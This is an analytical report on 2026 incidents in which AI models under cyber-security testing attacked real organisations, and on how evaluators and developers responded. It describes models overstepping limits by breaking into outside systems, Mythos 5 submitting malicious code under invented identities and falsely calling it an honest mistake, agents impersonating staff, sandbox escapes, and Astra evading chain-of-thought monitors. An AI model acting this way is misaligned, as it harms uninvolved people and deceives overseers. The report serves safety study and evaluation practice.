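The companies describe the internet access differently. OpenAI calls it a misconfiguration in tests that should have been isolated. Anthropic spoke of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Axios. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but argues that tests sometimes need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access.

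The difference affects the remedy. An engineer can correct a wrong setting, but if the vendor and the developer had different tests in mind, the prompt could wrongly state that the model was offline even when every setting was as the vendor intended. Irregular seems to accept that such a misunderstanding was part of the problem, because it plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its clients.

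### One failure or several

Irregular says that all the later disclosures concern the same issue Anthropic first made public on July 30, and that it began in a single test scenario. This account fits the OpenAI and Meta cases and the Opus 4.7 runs at Anthropic. It fits Anthropic's other three incidents less well. Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public registry, and two other models strayed after losing contact with their targets. Those incidents had the vendor and the open connection in common with the rest.

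The developers' disclosures all concern one vendor's test environments, and closing one kind of connection would have prevented every incident. Counting each disclosure as an unrelated failure could lead someone to conclude that test environments leak across the whole industry. Adding up the victims from each disclosure would also give too high a number, because Irregular says that different models attacked the same website.

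The runs are, however, separate evidence about the models. Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. That is a reasonable point about ability, but models with the same ability can behave differently once inside. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) relays a comparison from The Wall Street Journal, in which Opus 4.7 carried on after suspecting that the company was real, OpenAI's model assumed its target was part of the simulation, and Google's model stopped.

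This is close to a natural experiment, because several models faced much the same temptation, but it is a weak one, with only a handful of runs and each developer describing its own model. The transcript Anthropic published is from Mythos 5, which is not in the comparison.

### Who could have noticed

Irregular was in the best position to notice because it had built the environment, could inspect the network settings, and had logs from several clients' tests. Each developer could study only its own models' runs. The real website's server logs might have shown its owners an intruder, but not that the intruder was an AI model taking a test. A site with weak security was also unlikely to have anyone watching its logs closely.

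Irregular says the incidents were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Ordinary monitoring software also helps little because it flags most of the legitimate attacks in a hacking test. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, which involves thousands of simulations or more.

If incidents occur in 1 in 10,000 runs, a round of 5,000 independent runs has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. A developer who reviewed every transcript from that round without error would therefore still be more likely than not to find nothing. A vendor that pools logs from several clients has a better chance of finding an incident.

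These difficulties apply to anyone trying to judge a model's commands. Checking where the traffic goes is easier. In an environment that is supposed to be offline, any successful connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model was doing. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before the first run would probably have exposed the problem. If a test needs some internet access, the vendor can list the permitted addresses and investigate connections to any others.

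Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and says it fixed the fault before Anthropic's disclosure on July 30. It is expanding manual review of what models do during tests and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants to recheck fictional names before every run, because people keep registering new web addresses. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky outside tests, how it decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and what it expects of vendors on monitoring and stopping a run. Anthropic has also set new requirements for its partners.

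Irregular has also promised a white paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI said it would contribute to it. Most of what is known about the fixes comes from Irregular itself.

### A right to ask about old tests

Irregular told OpenAI about the fault two days after hearing from Anthropic. A smaller client might not hear as quickly, and a vendor with poor records might not know whom to tell. A commentary in SC Media therefore proposes that testing contracts give clients rights that continue after the test ends.

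The proposal includes a right to notice. Contracts usually require a vendor to report problems in the client's own test. The vendor would also have to report a serious defect in any configuration, software or shared service that the client's runs had used, even if someone else's test revealed it. The notice would identify the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, and any outside network activity. It would also state which evidence the vendor had examined and which was missing.

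Clients could also require the vendor to check whether any of their past runs used a configuration later found to be faulty. The vendor could do this without revealing anything about its other clients, but only if it had kept a dated record of each run.

| Record for each run | What the client could learn later |
|---|---|
| Version of the environment and test software | Whether the run used the faulty version |
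| Network access actually in force | Whether the model could have reached outside systems |
| List of targets and the results of name checks | Which outsiders the test might have affected |
| Model and safeguards used | Whether the test matched what the client had approved |
| Services shared with other clients | Whether a fault found in another client's test also applied |
| Reference number of the stored evidence | Where to find the logs and transcripts |

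The commentary's model is how companies manage changes to live software, recording which version ran, who approved it and what changed. Without such records, staff have to reconstruct old tests from whatever is left. Logs may have expired, and the people who ran a test may not be the ones who maintained its software.

The network access entry is the most important for cases like Irregular's, and also the easiest to get wrong. A vendor that copied the intended setting into the record would have written "no internet access" for runs that had it, so the vendor needs to measure access while the test is running. It also needs to keep records for a long time. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a vendor that deleted its logs after six months could not have helped investigate it.

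With these rights, news of a fault would spread once somebody had found it. They would not have led anyone to Irregular's fault, which was discovered because Anthropic searched its own transcripts. They also would not help the owners of the real website, who had no contract with anyone involved.

### Google's three companies

One of Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' systems in May during a capture-the-flag task run by Irregular. Sabin reports that the model guessed passwords until it got into one system, and used login details from a public repository to enter the other two. Google heard from Irregular in late July but said nothing publicly until September, when it confirmed the break-ins after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

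Anthropic's incidents date from January and April, although TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing* suggests that the Gemini incidents may have been the earliest of this kind. Irregular told reporters that Google's case was the same issue as the others. Press accounts differ on how many fictional companies shared a name with a real one. Sabin describes one, while TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* refers to several. If more than one name matched, Irregular's name checks had a wider problem than the single oversight it describes.

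Google's account consists mainly of statements to the press by Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering. She said the model had guessed its way into websites it mistook for part of the test, stopped in all three instances and "acted appropriately". Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and did not consider it misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google says it told the three companies and federal authorities. Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini.

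Google's model stopped all three times, which is better than what Opus 4.7 did. But if it had the same independent chance of stopping each time, three stops out of three would rule out only chances below about 37%, at the 5% significance level. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself in the original run, but it seldom backed off promptly in Anthropic's reruns. Google has published no comparable test, and no transcripts that would show how much evidence its model saw before it stopped.

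Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Companies that run bug bounties invite people to look and set rules in advance, but these three companies had not invited Gemini or set rules for it. Jack Cable, who heads the security company Corridor, objected that models were going beyond their permitted limits and carrying out real attacks, according to Anews.

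Google evidently learned of the incidents from its vendor, not from its own search. It does not appear to have said whether it has since searched the records of its other evaluations, as Anthropic did. Until it does, the three incidents are best read as only the ones Irregular found.

### METR's scan of its own tests

On August 31, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It did not report the number of runs, the search method or the detection rate, so outsiders cannot work out what incident rate the scan rules out. METR promised a more detailed update soon but does not appear to have published one by early December.

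The statement was a short note in a post about attacks on METR. In March somebody stole an access key for public AI models and used it for three weeks, running up about $600,000 in usage. METR was slow to notice partly because its evaluations already produced heavy usage and many strange error messages. Irregular has a similar problem because normal testing looks so much like an emergency in its logs that a real one does not stand out.

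An independent security researcher also reported a fault in METR's public transcript viewer that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some from sensitive models. METR found no sign that the attackers had used it. Keeping transcripts for years makes retrospective reviews possible, but it also increases the amount of data that could be stolen.

### An affected organisation that was watching

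In October, the owners of a website noticed for themselves that AI agents were targeting it. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, was testing whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them to find the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and never to give up. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in protections switched on, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

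On October 20 about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, for administrators' login details and private test records. Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to message its staff. Within three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened by rereading the agents' transcripts and alerted Epoch AI the next morning.

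The two organisations agreed to continue testing on a copy of the website. On October 23 some agents recognised the copy, returned to the real site, and got around Trajectory Labs' further restrictions. Epoch AI agreed to more tests with internet access from October 26, and the agents again sent tens of thousands of requests and impersonated staff.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs could not have established this as firmly from transcripts alone. Epoch AI could not tell from its own logs which model was involved, and relied on Trajectory Labs to identify it as Gemini.

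Most affected organisations would not have done as well. Epoch AI studies AI, and the agents were easy to notice because they sent more than three requests a second to the decoy. A lone model that logs in once with a valid password is much harder to notice. Trajectory Labs also read its transcripts within a day, while Google heard about its May incidents after roughly two months.

The test had nothing to do with hacking skill, so a search limited to hacking evaluations would have missed it. The order never to give up probably made the agents more aggressive than they would be in ordinary use. But Trajectory Labs ran the first test on the open internet without Epoch AI's permission, almost three months after Anthropic and OpenAI described what could go wrong. It has admitted this mistake and now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to security, according to Tom's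 Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on November 2.

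## The UK AI Security Institute stops and restarts its own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually reviews developers' models as an outsider, but in July 2026 models targeted strangers during a test that AISI was running itself. AISI had given the models internet access to make the test realistic. Once it discovered what they had done, it had to decide which tests to stop and what to change before running more.

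### What the agents did

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range, or simulated network, with an existing one. In its August 4 incident report, AISI says seven models made 122 runs, including 43 by Claude Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. All 10 involved one of those two models.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. According to XenoSpectrum, the model replied that the code was an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and kept trying until it reached its token limit. The project never accepted the code.

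Agents also tried to contact people directly and to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, although some had limited effects. It admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being careful. A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

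AISI's case gives little support to the idea that the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI is a government body and was reporting its own mistake, and GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service.

### Why 19 actions are not 19 incidents

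AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says these were not separate incidents, because most came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The total depends partly on how finely the investigators divided the activity. If an agent creates an account, submits code from it and then writes to the maintainer, an investigator could count one action or three.

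For the same reason, it is better to compare the models by number of runs than by the totals of 17 and two. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent and the conditions equal, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

But the runs were not fully independent, since some agents used what others had left behind. The instructions also varied, and in some runs they mistakenly prohibited access to the network that the model needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received these faulty instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of them. (These are not the same 10 runs as those with unsanctioned actions on the internet.) A fair comparison would give both models the same mix of correct and faulty instructions.

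Overall, 8% of AISI's runs contained unsanctioned actions, almost 2,000 times the rate of about 4 per 100,000 in Anthropic's July search. The two rates measure different things, because AISI counted failed attempts as well, while Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude had got into someone's systems. The conditions also differed. All of AISI's agents had a working internet connection, which many of Anthropic's runs may have lacked, and more than a third of AISI's runs used Mythos 5. Still, AISI's figure suggests that serious misbehaviour can be common when a capable model gets a very hard task and an open connection.

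### A deliberate connection

Anthropic distinguishes its incidents, in which a vendor's misconfiguration put Claude online, from those at AISI, which had chosen to give its agents internet access. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) also contrasts AISI's permissive setup with OpenAI's test, in which models broke out and reached Hugging Face. AISI's agents never left their sandbox, because they could attack outsiders through a connection they were allowed to use.

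Checking for an open connection before the test would probably have exposed Irregular's fault, but it would not have helped AISI, which already knew its connection was open. AISI needed to ask what a model might do with the connection. It says it had asked this about earlier models and accepted the risk. It did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

AISI also had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave people alone. It had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. The faulty instructions contributed to the behaviour by leading some agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs the agent did the same even with the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

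### What AISI stopped and changed

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the harmful code. AISI stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. The last step also kept staff from using those models for other work.

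AISI was somewhat lucky to get the alert. The agent had used the anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. General network monitoring might not have flagged an ordinary connection, because the agents were allowed to use the internet.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading, and began auditing older evaluations for similar behaviour. The older transcripts contained close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One person reading a message every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than a year to finish them, so AISI had to rely mainly on automated searches for the audit.

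GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had interacted with. AISI also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate, and arranged an independent review by METR.

In August, AISI announced three changes.

| | In July | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open as standard in hacking tests | Detailed network controls in the cyber ranges, and a justification each time staff grant access |
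| Monitoring | General security monitoring | Monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions during a run |
| Evaluation design | Some tasks had faulty instructions | Limits set in advance on what a misbehaving model could do, and checks that the intended solution works |

AISI presented these as lessons for itself and other evaluators, not as formal conditions for restarting, and its August report gave no restart date. The changes to network access should have been the easiest, because AISI already had detailed controls in all its other evaluations.

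On October 1 AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. By October 23 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described open internet access as no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, which suggests that AISI had resumed such testing by then under stricter rules. The same day, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote for AISI that it was still expanding its work on security, sandboxing and monitoring. AISI was also still sharing transcripts with METR for the independent review.

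### What a test loses offline

AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Without internet access, a model might appear less dangerous than it is, and its developer might release it with protections that are too weak, which could harm far more people than the test itself.

The argument for isolation is that a test should be safe even if the model behaves badly. AISI (2026) says in its October summary that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. With an open connection, the safety of people outside the test depends partly on how the model behaves, and those people have not agreed to take part.

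Testers can avoid much of the loss of realism by putting the necessary tools inside the sandbox or allowing connections only to approved addresses. The model then lacks only what the testers did not think to provide. That could still matter, because a skilled attacker may succeed by finding something nobody expected to be useful.

Open access can also make the results less accurate. Models sometimes look up solutions online, as AISI found in its study of cheating. And when an agent spends much of a run trying to persuade a stranger to accept its code, the testers learn less about whether it could have broken into the practice network.

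Restricted access has its own risks. The models that attacked Hugging Face got out through the service meant to supply software packages safely. Sandboxes can also leak information. In an experiment AISI published in April, a sandboxed agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and part of its research history, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

Testers can instead have another model simulate the internet. This ensures that no real person is affected, but the tested model may notice the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs in AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%. This is a serious problem for predicting whether a model would attack real people, but less of a problem for measuring skill,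 provided that the model still tries its best.

Restricted access seems the better default for most hacking tests. Testers keep most of what they need and can still open a connection for a particular test if they can justify it. AISI has reached much the same position.

### Two analyses of the same transcripts

On October 23 AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour. A few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted versions. The two teams discussed their findings with each other, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had worked entirely independently.

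Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its harmful code. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work to include facts indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5's output more often than not described an attack as harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 additions, the model still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section prohibiting the attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. The prohibition might work better in the operator's instructions, where such limits usually appear.

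Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked after acknowledging, when asked, that real people would be harmed. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated than any other model. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let it finish the task,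 but they had no access to training information that could confirm this.

Anthropic also replayed the incident. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic considered the behaviour about as serious as Mythos 5's earlier upload of a harmful package, although the model strayed slightly less from its task because it tried permitted methods first.

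Anthropic also examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. AISI had written in August that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack its systems. Both accounts can be true if that computer was inside the sandbox, but the August wording makes the agents sound more restrained than they were.

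### Why newer models attacked less often

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how common the behaviour was. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how far the model went towards attacking someone outside the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its chain of thought when it did not complete an attack.

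| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
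| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

This comparison is much fairer than 17 actions against two, because all the models faced the same scenarios. Mythos 5 was again far more aggressive than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 scored as well as Opus 5.5, but it mostly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for not attacking, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better. XenoSpectrum reported a disagreement over whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested, but the disagreement is narrow. Anthropic suggests only that training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues do not deny that it helped, but write that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to it, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that AISI was testing their alignment.

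Looking only at runs in which the model never mentioned being tested may not separate the explanations, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question, so it is unknown how often the model was aware of the test during the runs.

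The replay of the original incident is another reason for caution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever delivered harmful code in the 100 scenarios, but both often continued the attack when they started from the edited summary of Mythos 5's work. The newer models seem much better at not starting an attack than at abandoning one already under way. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay, and it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test.

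## How OpenAI and Anthropic decided what to pause

AISI tests models but does not train or sell them, so in July it could stop only its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had more options, because a developer can end a single test, suspend all tests of one kind, restrict work on one model, stop reinforcement learning or delay a release. These measures reduce different risks. Suspending hacking tests protects outsiders from the models under test, but not from models in reinforcement learning, which also run code and use tools. Delaying a release keeps a dangerous model from the public, but the company's staff may still be running it.

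Both companies used several of these measures between July and September, and press accounts sometimes treated them as one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic describes a narrower pause that covered the higher-risk environments, which are some of the practice tasks that models attempt during reinforcement learning. It did not say that it had stopped the rest.

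### What each company stopped

| Company | What it stopped | From | Until | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | A limited route reopened "fairly quickly", the rest case by case | The incident |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Not stated | Two weeks later | To secure research environments and extend monitoring |
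| OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | August 7 | Each piece of work complied; many had not by August 18 | Astra might have Critical hacking abilities |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not stated; on hold on August 18 | August 28 | To test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's release | Not stated | September 3, in stages | To strengthen and test protections |
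| Anthropic | All hacking evaluations | July 23 | Internal ones resumed after a brief pause, external ones by August 31 | Signs that Claude had reached the internet |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for pre-release models | After the July incidents | Several weeks later for most; some still paused on August 31 | To add live monitoring and strengthen sandboxes |

The companies gave few exact dates, so outsiders cannot work out how much testing or training most of these pauses prevented. In July Anthropic said it had stopped all its hacking evaluations, but its August post mentions only those of pre-release models.

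### OpenAI's two reasons for slowing down

OpenAI at first restricted much more than the test that had gone wrong. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the restrictions covered any run in its research clusters in which an advanced model could execute code or use internet-connected tools. Staff then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could safely resume.

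A second reason emerged on the night of August 6, when OpenAI concluded after several days of testing Astra that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards a model needs. A model reaches that level in hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter controls and let the rest continue.

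OpenAI probably paused reinforcement learning for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, not the finding about Astra. OpenAI did not answer questions about when the pause began, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, but on August 18 it described the pause as already over. The pause must therefore have begun by about August 4, before the finding. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and says the pause covered some of Astra's training.

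The largest run was part of the work on future versions of Astra. While it was on hold, OpenAI did smaller-scale training and evaluations. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experimental runs. It did not publish the requirements in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the run met them.

### The evidence before Astra's release

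OpenAI published most of its evidence about Astra's behaviour after the large run had restarted. On September 1 it described tests of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. The tests used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal.

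These results suggest that Astra is an improvement, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because the tests were simulated and OpenAI's post did not give the number of tests. Without that number, readers cannot tell how high the true failure rate could be. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

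AISI's October results are a good reason to take that warning seriously. In its simulated hacking challenges, Astra tried to deliver harmful code to outsiders far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But Astra usually recognised the simulation, so it may have attacked only because the targets weren't real. Astra may likewise have behaved well in OpenAI's tests because it recognised them as tests.

Astra also weakened one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. When researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that it had seen this mainly when it instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall to break safety restrictions. This suggests that the monitors will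 be needed less often, but it doesn't show that they will work well.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers over the following days. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the most powerful hacking abilities, so the release depended partly on limiting access to them. The restarted training run depended instead on security and alignment inside OpenAI.

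### What the Preparedness Framework required

For Critical hacking ability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, the rule lets OpenAI resume once it has written the standard, but elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm during development. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint described the halt as lasting until the safeguards meet the standard, which is stricter than the rule's wording.

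On August 7 OpenAI had not yet formally found that Astra was Critical. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that the company forecasts will reach that level, but it does not explicitly require a halt. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that lacked those safeguards, which was consistent with the framework.

The framework could be read more strictly. It treats the results of any one round of capability tests as a lower bound, because better tools and methods may reveal more ability. If tests cannot rule out the Critical level, the developer has good reason to assume that the model has reached it. But OpenAI had already tightened its controls, and by August 18 some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements.

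OpenAI announced its formal finding on September 1, 25 days after first raising the possibility. In the same announcement, it said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The public record therefore shows no period in which OpenAI had declared Astra Critical and halted all its development. Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the finding to avoid the rule, since it disclosed its suspicion within a day. But a less careful developer could keep a model in the "cannot rule out" category while continuing to train it.

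OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It does not appear to have done so in time. It was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and its September 1 finding used the existing thresholds. The existing version sets out detailed safeguards only for the lower level, High. OpenAI listed many new controls for Astra but does not appear to have published a Critical standard that outsiders could use to judge them.

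The framework also left the final decision with OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or delegate appoints its members and may act without it. A board committee can review the decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The Hugging Face case was different because the halt rule depends on what a model can do, not on what it has done. The framework requires OpenAI to review its safeguards when it finds they are not working as expected, but does not specify which tests or training runs must stop. OpenAI therefore had to use its own judgement about the first restrictions and the two-week pause. The framework gave more direction on Astra by requiring extra safeguards during development, but OpenAI still had to decide which work met them and when the large run could restart.

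### How Anthropic restarted

Anthropic restarted internal hacking evaluations after adding a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and began asking pre-release models to look for ways out, so that it could fix any flaws they found.

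These measures should reduce the risk, but the classifier could also affect the results. If the classifier stops a model that was following a permitted route to its target, the run may look like a failure. Testers would need to record such runs separately, or the model could seem less capable than it is.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to new practices, most of which address faults that contributed to the summer's incidents. The practices apply in full when these organisations run hacking evaluations with their own test software, sandboxes or agents.

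| New practice | Fault that it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default, and a check of the setup before every evaluation | Irregular's environments were online without anyone knowing |
| A supervised attempt by the model to escape the sandbox before testing begins | OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw |
| Confirmation that the task is solvable | Some models looked elsewhere when they could not complete their task |
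| Limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" | Anthropic's prompts wrongly said that Claude had no access |
| A live monitor that alerts a person and ends runs that break the limits | Nobody noticed Anthropic's incidents as they happened |

The check before every evaluation is probably the most valuable, since it would have exposed the open connection whatever the model intended to do. Written limits are less reliable. Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within three turns, and a prompt may have to remain effective for more than a thousand actions.

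Partners that need internet access can still get it, and Anthropic works with them to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. Anthropic said on August 31 that external evaluations had resumed under the new practices, but it did not say how it checks that partners follow them.

Anthropic needed a modified classifier to restart reinforcement learning. A monitor that affects the model's score in training could teach the model to avoid detection instead of staying within its limits. Anthropic said it had designed the classifier to prevent this, but did not explain how. Some environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready.

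### What Anthropic's policy required

Anthropic's own rules did not require any of these pauses. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic abandoned that commitment on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor, one executive argued that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the change as part of a wider retreat from commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

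Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, was in force in July. It sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for hacking. It requires Anthropic to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

In one, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good. In all other cases, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing"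 to make its models safer.

The July incidents met neither condition. Anthropic had found models attacking outsiders during tests, not automating research. The original promise probably would not have forced a pause either, because the thresholds recorded in the policy's change log concern weapons and AI research. So although the February change weakened Anthropic's commitments, it probably made little difference to the decision to stop hacking tests.

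Anthropic stopped those tests on the first day of its search, though no rule required it to. OpenAI had a written halt rule but still made most of its decisions case by case. Rules could still have helped earlier. When OpenAI resumed hacking tests in early July, the leaders handling its service failure did not know about the agents' message board. A rule that tests could resume only after staff found out what the agents had been doing might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

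### The case for and against stopping tests

A pause in testing immediately protects people outside the company. If a model is likely to attack real systems and nobody knows whether the sandbox is sealed, every further run puts those people at risk for the developer's benefit. This is a strong reason to stop until staff understand the fault, as Anthropic did.

However, a pause only postpones the risk unless the developer changes something. A round of tests that has a 40% chance of containing an incident now will have the same chance two weeks later. If the developer uses the two weeks to make each run ten times less likely to contain an incident, the chance for the round falls to about 5%.

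Stopping tests also removes the main way to find out how dangerous a model is. OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical because it was still running hacking tests less than three weeks after detecting suspicious activity from the Hugging Face incident. If it had stopped all those tests and continued training, it might have had a Critical model without knowing. The halt rule could not have helped, because OpenAI uses test results to decide whether the rule applies.

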